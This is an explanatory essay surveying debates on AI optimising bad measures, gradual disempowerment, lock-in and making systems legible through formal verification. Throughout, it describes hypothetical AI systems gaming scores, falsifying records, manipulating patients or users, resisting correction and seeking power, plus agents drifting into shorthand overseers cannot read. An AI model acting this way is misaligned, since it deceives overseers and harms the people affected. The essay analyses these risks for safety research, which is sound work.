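| Factory and auditors (2021) | An excellent quarter | The accounts |
| Drones in the war game (2021) | A safe city | Messages from the city |
| The final failure (2021) | Permanent good news | The sensors and data |
| Police hide their failures (2019) | A good record | The record |
| Companies manipulate consumers (2019) | Higher profits | What consumers want or believe |
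| Police create a false sense of security (2019) | People who say they feel safe | What people believe |
| Advisers manipulate investors (2019) | Apparent impact | What investors believe |

The first four are cases of false reporting, and in each, someone who learned the facts from another source could show that the record was wrong. The 2021 story is therefore weak support for the premise that overseers see a true record, since its frauds and its ending both depend on false records.

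The manipulated consumers are the clearest case of reshaping. The company's profits are real and its accounts are accurate, but profit was supposed to indicate value to consumers, and the company changed the consumers instead of making something better. The false sense of security is also reshaping if the score is a survey of how safe people feel, because people answer it truthfully. If the survey is supposed to show how safe they are, its results now mislead in the same way as a broken sensor's readings.

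When the score is somebody's opinion, reshaping and false reporting can happen in a single step, because the person is both the thing measured and the measuring instrument. Suppose the hospital stops counting falls and asks patients whether the ward is keeping them safe. An AI could persuade them that walking is dangerous and that only bed rest has saved them. They would honestly answer yes, which would give the AI a high score, but the hospital would learn nothing about their care. The investors' case is similar, though if their advisers also make up the figures, the record is false in the ordinary sense too.

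Reshaping the world can also make it easier to falsify the record. If patients stay in bed, fewer people are in the corridor to see a fall that the AI files under another heading. An AI might also reshape the world to protect a false record. In his interview with Filan, Christiano gives the example of an AI that runs a warehouse's deliveries and learns to tamper with the delivery times used to train it. People find out, correct the figures and train the AI on the corrected data. The AI might then learn to concentrate on deliveries, or it might learn that tampering works as long as no correction reaches the data centre. To act on the second lesson, it would have to control the people and equipment that could send a correction, which means changing much more of the world than a delivery time.

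### Russell's claim about predictable users

Christiano's consumers are hypothetical, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that something similar is already happening on social media, where recommendation systems choose the posts and videos each user sees. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that developers train these systems to maximise clicks or time on the platform. He said that theory and simulations suggest the systems learn to do so by gradually changing users' behaviour, "with the goal of making the user more predictable". He added, as common sense and without offering data, that people with extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, so users as a whole would become more polarised even though the algorithm is politically neutral.

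If Russell is right, this is a clear case of reshaping. Suppose a user clicks on 10 percent of the cooking videos she sees and 5 percent of the political ones, but a month of political videos would raise the second figure to 30 percent. A system rewarded only for today's clicks will show her cooking. If it is rewarded for the whole year's clicks, it does better by showing her politics from the start and changing her tastes, which would average almost 28 percent over the year, against 10 percent for cooking. Her clicks are all genuine, but the system hasn't become any better at finding what she originally liked.

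The example also shows that predictability is only part of the incentive. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. The platform profits from users whose tastes are easy to satisfy, which is how *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the incentive. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people who hold them strongly click more. Russell co-wrote the paper and cites it in his testimony. In its simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only immediate clicks did so less. But the researchers chose the model of how users' preferences change. For real platforms, they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence "has yet to be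 measured".

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of it in about 51 million Amazon book ratings posted between 1998 and 2018. He used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that estimates how much rating activity it takes for a user to show that their taste in a category has changed. The barrier rose over the period, as expected if Russell's claim is right. But Rystrøm had no data on the recommendations people saw and no comparison group of readers who saw none. The measure can also be calculated only for users whose tastes changed, which left 50,626 of roughly 15 million and excluded anyone whose tastes had become completely fixed.

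Studies of what people buy and watch have mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes recommenders that led each customer to buy a wider range of products, while overall sales became concentrated on fewer products. That doesn't look like a narrowing of each person's tastes, but people who buy a wider range of products might well be easier to predict if they buy the same ones as everyone else.

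*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides stronger evidence that recommenders and users affect each other. In a large field experiment, a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75 percent, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. According to the researchers, the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from this and kept people watching. Because the demand already existed, the result doesn't show that the system created new tastes or made anyone more predictable.

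Russell told the senators that secrecy at social media companies had made large-scale tests impossible. The sleep-reminder experiment suggests that such tests are possible on at least one platform. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign some users to a recommender rewarded for long-term engagement and others to one that doesn't learn from their behaviour. After some months, they would show both groups the same new videos and check which group's clicks were easier to predict.

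## The sceptical view: bad measures are noticed and corrected

Sceptics agree that people often choose poor measures, but they expect people to notice the bad results and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. They also question whether ease of measurement matters as much as Christiano thinks, and whether such a mistake could become permanent.

### Dantzig's diet

In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm, a method for making a total as large or as small as possible within fixed limits. Its first big test was a diet problem from the economist George Stigler, who had listed 77 foods and their prices and wanted the cheapest combination that met nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the answer, a diet that cost $39.69 a year.

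Dantzig later tried the method on himself. He told the story in a 1990 essay, and Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) includes long extracts from it. In the early 1950s he was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He gave RAND's computer data on more than 500 foods, set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and asked for the diet that would make him feel fullest. His proxy for that was simple:

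fullness = weight of the food − weight of the water in it

Dantzig told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer chose. The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so a litre of it scored about as well as a kilogram of solid food.

Dantzig took vinegar off the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes. The computer then chose two pounds of bran, and after he limited the bran, two pounds of molasses. Anne then took over and planned his meals herself, using some good ideas she had found in the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

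One critic of Christiano's essay, writing on an internet forum at the end of 2019, thought that people normally try a new technology on everything, quickly see where it gives silly answers and stop using it there, usually without much harm. People went on caring about things like love and justice after computers arrived, though someone in 1950 might have worried that an age of algorithms would have no place for what nobody can compute. They mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve.

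Another forum member replied that Dantzig's program only gave advice, so Anne could laugh at the vinegar it recommended because nobody had bought any. An AI agent that ordered the groceries itself might have had the vinegar delivered, and an AI that writes care plans can keep patients in bed before anyone questions the idea.

The diet's mistakes were also unusually easy to spot. Stigler had warned that people probably needed undiscovered nutrients. A computed diet that lacked one of them could have looked sensible and made Dantzig ill months later. Bed rest on a hospital ward is closer to that hard-to-spot kind of mistake than to a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar.

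People can take a long time to correct a measure even when staff know it is misleading. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. Its figures affect promotions and pay. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 percent. The misreporting eventually came out. A 40 percent fall is still a large improvement, although Clarke notes that police forces made other successful changes at the same time.

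### Whether ease of measurement is the limit that matters

The 2019 critic also asked why Christiano had singled out ease of measurement. AI had other limits at the time, such as its need for huge datasets and its weakness at working out cause and effect, and any of these could make progress lopsided. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred figures for it, which is too few to train a large AI model. One reply was that researchers would probably overcome the other limits, but that getting AI to do what people mean, rather than just what they measure, was the problem most likely to remain.

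The critic saw no sign of the predicted harm, though it should have started to appear well before AI became very powerful. Defenders of the warning cited recommender systems and biased policing algorithms as examples. But the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who thought Clarke's essay was good overall, doubted the policing example. He wasn't sure people would be wrong to choose a biased algorithm if the alternative was biased humans, more crime and higher costs.

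There is now much better evidence about which tasks are easy for AI. Mathematical proofs are at the easy extreme, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, and AI systems have since solved open research problems in the same way.

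AI agents also do well at research when a benchmark can score the result. In Anthropic's April 2026 study *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents looked for ways to train a model without giving it the correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, their method scored 0.97, where 1 would match a model trained on the correct answers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured all ten. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. At those rates,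 a model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the agents and 68 with the human researchers.

The agents achieved this by repeated testing, the kind of trial and error Christiano had in mind. But their best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had held back, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In this case, improving the measured score also improved behaviour the agents had not been optimising for, as a sceptic would hope.

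AI models are much less impressive at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which one experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark included only judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimated that an experienced human would pick the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time.

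With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Small differences between models are even less reliable. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the model had also done little thinking and could not search the web. The test also treats the experts' preference as the right answer, but nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research.

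These results fit Christiano's claim that AI will improve faster at goals that are easy to check. They don't show that checking is the reason, because quick, automatic checks also let an AI practise a lot using few resources. They also don't show that anyone is worse off. A correct proof is what the mathematicians wanted, provided that the Lean version states the right theorem. The warning is about work that can pass the check without being done well, and neither the proofs nor TASTE tests what happens in such cases.

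### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a reason why organisations might use AI work that nobody has checked properly. In their economic model, computing power and accumulated knowledge make it cheaper and cheaper to automate a task. Checking the result still takes human time and experience, so its cost falls much less. They divide work into four groups:

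| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check the results in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, more work moves into the runaway risk zone.

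Suppose an AI's care plan saves a hospital $100, and a proper check would cost $120. An unchecked plan causes $150 of harm on average, but the hospital pays only $30 of that, and patients and their families bear the rest. The hospital gains $70 by using the plan unchecked, but the hospital, patients and families together lose $50. If the hospital had to pay for all the harm, it would go back to having nurses write the plans.

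Correction could also get harder over time. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies that automate junior jobs will train fewer of the experts they later need to check the AI's work. Using a second AI to check the first may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors. The researchers call the possible result a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little real benefit.

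This model is theoretical, and its pessimistic outcome depends on checking remaining expensive. Lean has already made proofs very cheap to check, though care plans have no obvious equivalent. The economists expect a much better outcome if people invest in checking and make companies liable for the harm they cause. A sceptic could accept most of the model and expect insurers and courts to bring about these changes.

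### Ngo and Christiano on competition

An organisation may keep using a measure it knows is bad if dropping it would mean losing to a rival. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether this pressure would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. He argued that voters hardly look at most laws, so politicians have little need for an AI that writes the perfect vote-winning bill. He added that the biggest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, and that governments can punish a company that does serious harm. Ngo also expected AI to make societies rich enough to tolerate a lot of inefficiency.

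Christiano replied that his argument didn't depend on fiercer competition. Ngo thought pursuing a measurable goal would give an organisation an advantage only if others judged it by that measure. For example, a company that maximises this year's revenue might go bankrupt and lose to one that looks after its long-term business. Christiano answered that profit, growth and long-term survival are also measurable, and that companies already use short-term figures to pursue them.

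Much of the exchange then concerned the difference between measuring to train an AI and measuring to decide whether to keep using it. Training requires feedback that developers can collect easily and often, but they can put far more time and effort into gathering evidence for the later decision. The hospital might train its AI on the weekly number of falls, for instance, then spend a year finding out how many former patients can still walk to the shops. Ngo argued that the AI would not game the second measure because it had never trained on that measure. He imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

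On the ward, that follow-up study would probably expose the bed rest. Christiano worried that developers would then use such studies to select or train the next AI, because they want systems that do well on the best available evidence. He thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. But even that evidence is still a measure, and a system could learn to satisfy it without learning to do what people want.

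An AI trained to follow instructions on short tasks might keep following them on long ones, or it might have learned to do whatever gets a high rating. Which of these happens depends on how its training carries over to new situations, which researchers call generalisation. Ngo thought the first more natural, since an AI sees instructions throughout training and early on isn't much good at fooling people. Christiano put the chance of a helpful kind of generalisation, if developers really try, at very roughly 25 to 75 percent. Ngo ended up more sympathetic to the argument than he had been at the start, partly because he had misread it as being about simple systems that don't understand the world. Neither had experiments that could settle the question.

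### Clarke's five ways to get stuck

If an expensive study did expose the bed rest, the hospital could change the care plans. Clarke asked why a whole society might be unable to do the same, and identified five mechanisms that could lead to lock-in.

| Mechanism | How it prevents correction | Clarke's example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up the AI falls behind those who keep it | Power companies that burn fossil fuels |
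| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the AI lobby against reform | Facebook's $17 million of lobbying in 2019 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measures look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Disputes about the causes of climate change |
| Dependency and deskilling | People need the AI and can no longer do its work | Early farmers who lost the skills to live by foraging |
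| Opposition | The AI resists attempts to change or replace it | British colonists in New Zealand |

Even the Dantzigs would have had a problem if Anne had forgotten how to plan a meal. Clarke imagines deskilling across a whole society, which has closed most of its medical, law and business schools because AI does the work of doctors, lawyers and managers. That society might find out that the AI was pursuing the wrong goals and have nobody to replace it.

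Clarke considers New Zealand a fairly close analogy. In 1769 Māori were the only people living there. They later sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future.

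Farming is a different sort of precedent. It supported larger populations, so farming communities displaced many foraging ones, and the farmers couldn't return to foraging without starving. Clarke notes that farming arguably made the average person's life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet, though researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons.

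Clarke says these precedents are far from decisive, and leaves open how bad a locked-in future would be. Humans might slowly die out, or they might live well but have limited influence over what happens next.

### Does lock-in require AI that seeks power?

A later forum critic, who admired Clarke's essay, argued that none of the five mechanisms would cause a permanent catastrophe unless the AI itself sought power, meaning that it tried to gain influence and keep people from taking that influence back.

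Short-term incentives and ambiguity make problems hard to solve, but the critic saw no reason why they should get much worse over the next few centuries, which would give people time to find an answer. Regulatory capture comes from companies with bad values and could happen even if their AI did exactly what they asked. Dependency would make it hard to give up AI, but people could still improve the AI they depend on. YouTube, for example, first had its recommender maximise clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback, without having to shut it down. Only the fifth mechanism clearly prevents correction, and it assumes an AI that seeks power.

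Clarke's precedents partly support this. The Māori lost control to people who had their own aims and were willing to fight for them. But farming became very hard to reverse even though wheat had no aims, because the communities that adopted it outgrew the others. It is less clear that this was a catastrophe, since farming eventually made much richer societies possible.

One participant in the discussion agreed with the critic that power-seeking AI was the main way the problem would become permanent. They thought that without power-seeking AI, bad measures might stop people from using AI to govern themselves better, but this would be a missed opportunity comparable to the failings of schools.

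In a separate discussion, another commenter suggested that AI could come to seek power without planning to. If companies try many AI systems and keep the most profitable, they may end up with ones that deceive people and gain influence, because those earn more. The market would then have selected for a sort of power-seeking. This possibility makes the critic's condition easier to meet than it first appears.

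### The case for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the most developed argument that people could permanently lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI to take it. It mainly argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not function without them. Wages have made up around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so companies need people to do the work and buy the products. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, officials and police, any of whom might refuse an order.

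If AI did nearly all of this work, people would lose that leverage, even if every AI system followed its owner's instructions. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares this with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. The comparison isn't perfect, since Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

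Sceptics might expect the state to step in if the economy stopped serving people. The paper argues that this could move the problem without solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy food again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence that government, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

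Meanwhile, the usual measures could look excellent. In the milder outcome the paper describes, people grow richer and crime falls, but people have less and less say over where the economy or the law is heading. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford basic necessities. According to the paper, both outcomes would probably be hard to undo, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing them.

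The critic who focuses on power-seeking could reply that people can redirect AI systems that still follow instructions. According to the paper, a country that did so alone would fall behind, so success would depend on international coordination. This again raises the question of competition, on which Ngo and Christiano disagreed. The paper's argument also depends on AI replacing almost all human work, because partial replacement would leave people with some of their leverage.

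Even if the paper is right, it supports only part of the warning. It explains how people could become unable to correct a mistake, but its argument doesn't require AI to game a score or reshape anything to suit one. On the hospital ward, a daughter's complaint about her father's bed rest can influence the hospital because it needs patients' money or taxpayers' support, and because nurses can refuse to follow a bad plan. If the hospital didn't need patients, taxpayers or nurses, she might be unable to get her father out of bed even with data proving she was right.

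## The opposite view: parts of the world should be made easier to check

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the trouble with measures. An overseer who can't check something important can look for a better measure, or can change the thing itself so that a simple check is enough. Hospitals do the second when they put a barcode on every patient's wristband. A nurse scans the wristband and the drug packet, and a mismatch shows up before the patient takes the drug. The barcode makes the ward more legible, meaning easier to check, and it makes patients safer. Supporters of deliberate legibility want to see much larger parts of the world redesigned like this, so that people can rely on AI there.

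### Learning about the world, then simplifying it

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, made the most detailed case for this view in a 2026 series of posts for his newsletter, Structure and Guarantees. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a written statement of what it should do.

In *Codesign for Legibility (to AI and Everyone Else)*, Chlipala argues that so many problems seem to need enormous AI models because languages, bodies and road networks evolved through small changes, and nothing penalised designs for being hard to understand. He suggests measuring a problem's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest model that handles it well enough. Machine learning usually adds bits as a model fits the world more closely. Chlipala wants developers to alternate between learning about the world and changing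 it so that a shorter model will do.

Suppose a hospital's doctors write prescriptions by hand and an AI model reads them. The model has one million weights at 16 bits each, or 16 million bits in all. The doctors prescribe only about 1,000 drugs, so the hospital has them choose from a menu instead. A list of 1,000 names of 20 letters each takes about 160,000 bits, a hundredth as much, and the software never misreads an entry. However, the menu may have no place for notes that doctors used to add by hand, such as "crush it, he can't swallow tablets."

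Chlipala's examples become more speculative as he goes on. Programs had to extract information from web pages laid out for human readers until website owners began to offer APIs, which are interfaces designed for software. Programming languages could change so that AI finds bugs more easily, and self-driving cars could run on roads more like subway tunnels. AI agents could stop using natural language with each other. Eventually people might replace some of their organs with artificial ones that are easier to understand.

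The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) had already described the spread of sensors, tags and online records as "enveloping", or adapting the world to suit machines. Syndicate's introduction to a symposium on his work compares this to a dishwasher. The machine doesn't have to wash dishes as a person does, because someone built a closed box around a simple mechanism that works there. Floridi saw enveloping as a great opportunity, but also asked what risks came with a world increasingly friendly to computers.

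### The autonomous factory

In *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, Chlipala gives a recipe for building a legible region:

1. Find a part of the economy where AI can make all the decisions.
2. Design that region together with the AI agents in it, so that they can understand it as cheaply as possible.
3. Write an interface with the rest of the world, meaning a precise promise about what the region will deliver.

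His main example is a factory with no people inside, where the machines don't have to understand speech or avoid workers. They follow fixed paths with markers that are easy to detect, so they may not need cameras. Customers send in orders and receive goods. The specification covers the goods and anything else that could affect people outside, such as toxic fumes.

Chlipala compares this with the way engineers made electricity suitable for computing. The voltage in a wire can take any value in a range, which is awkward for calculation. Engineers therefore design components whose voltages cluster at two extremes, and count everything above a dividing line as a one and everything below it as a zero. If zero volts means zero, five volts means one and the line is at 2.5, a disturbance that lowers five volts to four still leaves a one. A programmer can then work with ones and zeros without knowing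 any electrical engineering. Cosmic rays still occasionally flip a bit, but rarely enough that people can usually ignore them.

Unlike Scott's officials, who simplified places for their own benefit, Chlipala simplifies the factory for the machines inside it. Its software may even use languages that no human can read. A visitor might be as baffled as the investigator who takes a factory apart in Christiano's 2021 story. But the visitor would have a proof that the factory does what was promised, in addition to its results, which are all Christiano's investigator has to go on.

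### What a proof leaves to get right

A proof about one program can fail in practice because of something underneath it, such as a faulty compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a processor. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* therefore recommends proving all the layers together. Chlipala and his colleagues did this for a small system that controls a lightbulb over the internet. In simplified form, the proof has three links:

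circuits follow their description → processor runs instructions correctly

processor runs instructions correctly → program behaves as written

program behaves as written → bulb switches only on a valid command

Together, they prove that if the circuits follow their description, the bulb switches only in response to a valid command. The combined result doesn't include the intermediate statements, so an auditor doesn't need to read them.

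This matters because layers are often built on conflicting assumptions. Say a program has a list of 100 items and tries to read the 101st. The programmer may assume that the computer returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's designers treat the read as an error that lets the compiler do anything, including removing a later safety check. Each layer could be proved correct under its own assumption, but a proof of the whole system would fail and expose the conflict.

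Proof also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives the example of an online service that adds positive numbers and whose specification requires every output to be positive. If attackers could run their own code on the service, they could make it return zero. A proof that every output is positive therefore also proves that attackers can't run their own code on it, even though the specification doesn't mention attackers.

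For a factory, people would still have to get the outer interface right, along with the assumptions about the physical world that the proofs rest on. The lightbulb proof, for example, doesn't cover a switch that catches fire. A critic of proof-based AI safety made a similar point on an internet forum about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used exhaustive checks to rule out design errors in part of the landing computer, but these couldn't guarantee a safe landing. The critic cited an estimate that programming faults account for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

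Writing the outer promise may be harder than proving that a system keeps it. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal verification company Galois, argues that most systems have no coherent specification to write down, though compilers and cryptographic software are exceptions. Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF file format, which has an official standard and billions of working examples. Programs that open PDFs try to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way, so most of the files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The resulting specification didn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

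Galois expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, after which people would verify every compiler and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." AI systems now prove research-level mathematical theorems, so that point may be near. Chlipala could reply that the PDF format developed around people's messy habits and that a new factory could use a format designed to be specified, though that reply works only where people can start from scratch.

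### A million lines of code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a software product without letting humans write any of the code. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, OpenAI's Codex agents had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents and merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

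Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames more on the agents' environment than on the agents themselves, so the engineers made the repository easier for agents to work in. They divided each part of the product into a fixed order of layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and let code depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checkers called linters reject code that breaks this rule, with error messages that include instructions for fixing it. Other linters enforce naming rules and limit file size.

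The team preferred "boring" technologies because agents tend to understand them better. Sometimes it had an agent rewrite part of a public library instead of working around code whose behaviour was hard to see. One such rewrite, a small tool that limits how many tasks run at once, has tests covering every line.

An agent can't use decisions that exist only in a chat thread or in colleagues' heads, so the engineers also had to write these down in files in the repository. Scott's planners ignored this kind of local practical knowledge. The engineers could record much of it because they had it themselves, and they noticed when an agent went wrong without it.

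The structure didn't stay tidy on its own, because agents copied whatever patterns they found, including bad ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later turned their preferences into rules, and agents now look for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute, though nobody has to review a change before it is merged.

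The experiment supports part of Chlipala's argument, since engineers got useful work from agents after redesigning the agents' working environment. But OpenAI's models also improved during those months, and no second team tried the project without the rules, so nobody can say how much the redesign contributed. The rules also fall short of proofs. In *Harness Engineering*, a response from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) objects that the rules mostly keep the code tidy and that OpenAI's account describes no verification of what the product does. Agents do run the application, reproduce bugs and test their repairs, but Lopopolo gives no figures for how often the product fails. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code.

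Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years, where human judgement helps most, or how the arrangement will change as models improve. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment. Five months is a short time for a test of this kind, since the German spruce plantations did well for most of a century before declining.

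### The fear of a world nobody can follow

Another argument for deliberately making the world easier to check is that AI may otherwise make society far harder to understand. On an AI safety forum, one researcher argued that this could happen even if AI served each of its users faithfully. The researcher thought people would lose track of important developments and become unable to hold the economy to account unless they worked very hard to keep society's overall structure fairly simple. Another participant suggested that good AI assistants could follow events on people's behalf. The researcher replied that giving everyone a stronger assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and wanted AI systems whose benefits and fairness outsiders can see for themselves.

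*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how part of this could happen. AI agents that work together on the open internet might gradually replace natural language with shorthand that suits them better. Efficiency alone could favour the change, even if the agents had nothing to hide. No organisation governs the whole internet, so none would be responsible for stopping it. People might keep collecting logs for some time before realising that nobody could read them. The report calls this "legibility collapse". The term refers to the legibility of AI systems, but the loss would spread to any market or public service that ran on their messages.

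The report treats this mostly as a possibility, since nobody has yet seen agents take over the design of their surroundings on a large scale, but it does find early signs. According to UK research that Reid and colleagues cite, the share of certain online tools for agents that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. This figure shows how fast agents are building their own surroundings, but it is little evidence of whether people can follow them, since AI-written tools can be readable. Anthropic's documentation for its model Fable 5 provides more direct evidence, as it discusses a tendency towards illegible reasoning after training for performance.

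One remedy is to make agents attach a readable explanation to each message, but the explanation might not match the agent's real reasons. Reid and colleagues leave open whether people must be able to read every action or whether translation tools or separate records would be enough.

Chlipala wants agents to drop natural language, which is close to the danger described in the Australian report. But people can still check a format that isn't ordinary English if someone publishes it and keeps agents to it. Any competent programmer can look up what a web API request means, for example, whereas shorthand that emerges because it happened to work has no manual. A designed format could even be easier to audit than English, which is full of ambiguity.

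The forum researcher wants people to be able to follow society as a whole, while Chlipala would let them ignore the inside of each region and read only its promise. In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, he imagines clusters of AI agents that interact almost entirely with one another, with a few gatekeepers that deal with humans. People would have much less to keep up with if the promises were short and covered what they cared about. If a promise left out something they cared about, they would have to look inside a region that nobody had designed for them to understand.

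### What the simplification removes

Scott's history is a reason to ask what a simpler design takes away and who has to live without it. The answer depends a lot on who was there before the design.

| Place | Who uses it | What a simpler design could remove | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code repository | A few engineers and their agents | Freedom to write code in their own style | Engineers who chose the rules |
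| Automated factory | Machines inside, neighbours outside | Jobs, or clean air if the promise omits a pollutant | Former workers and neighbours |
| Street | Drivers, pedestrians, traders, children | Crossing anywhere, stopping to talk | Mostly people on foot |
| School | Pupils and teachers | Lessons that change to suit the class | Pupils, who usually can't leave |

OpenAI's engineers removed very little that anyone wanted, because they started with an empty repository and could change a bad rule the same afternoon. Even in software, this is much harder with an old program. Böckeler doubts that adding such rules to existing programs is always worthwhile, since many are so irregular that an automatic checker would produce an overwhelming number of warnings. Some of those irregularities are mistakes, but others may be the only record of what a particular customer needed.

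Streets are irregular for similar reasons. Shavel, in *The Future of AVs is about Roads as much as AI*, argues that cities need to rethink their streets for self-driving cars. Clearer markings might help everyone, but sealing off a street like a subway tunnel might not. Suppose a city fences off a road, saving 1,000 car passengers one minute each per day and adding six minutes each for 300 people who used to walk straight across. The passengers gain 1,000 minutes a day and the walkers lose 1,800. A city that measured only car journeys would record an improvement, and this would be reshaping in the same sense as bed rest on the hospital ward.

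In *Simpler User Interfaces in an AI Future*, Chlipala suggests that software used by other programs can require them to follow a specification and withdraw its guarantees from any that break it. That seems reasonable for programs, which can prove that they comply, but he notes that humans probably wouldn't read the terms. On a street, the same approach would mean requiring children to behave predictably so that cars can behave predictably too.

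His recipe partly guards against this, because its first step is to find a place where AI can make all the decisions. A factory may qualify, but a school with pupils in it can't. The danger is that someone skips the first step and simplifies a place for machines while people still have to live or learn there.

### Writing unwanted effects into the interface

The promise can cover some unwanted effects. For example, a city could require a proof that the factory never releases more than a set amount of any of 40 listed solvents. But the factory's AI might then redesign the process around a solvent that isn't on the list, and the proof would remain valid even if that solvent made the neighbours ill.

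A better promise would list what may leave the building, such as finished goods, filtered air, clean water and a limited amount of heat, and forbid everything else. This approach resembles the specification for the adding service, which rules out attacks by stating what the service should do instead of listing everything that could go wrong. Such a list suits a factory because a factory has walls and few things need to pass through them. A school has no such boundary, since its purpose is to send out people who have changed in ways nobody can fully list.

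Even a closed system can have an output that its designers overlooked. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* mentions secrets that leak through timing. For example, a program might check an eight-letter password and stop at the first wrong letter. Its answers are always correct, so it satisfies a specification that covers only the answers. However, a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who times the program can work out the password one letter at a time in at most 208 guesses (8 × 26), instead of up to 209 billion (26⁸). The forum post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* treats proof as one of several layers of defence, one that confines errors to side channels like this and to mismatches between the specification and the world.

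The Prussian and Saxon foresters couldn't have promised to preserve the soil's fertility, because they didn't yet know what it depended on. Better science helps with that problem. The foresters could easily have found out that villagers needed fodder and firewood, but the villagers had no part in deciding what the forest was for. The villagers needed a say in the specification, which no proof could have given them.

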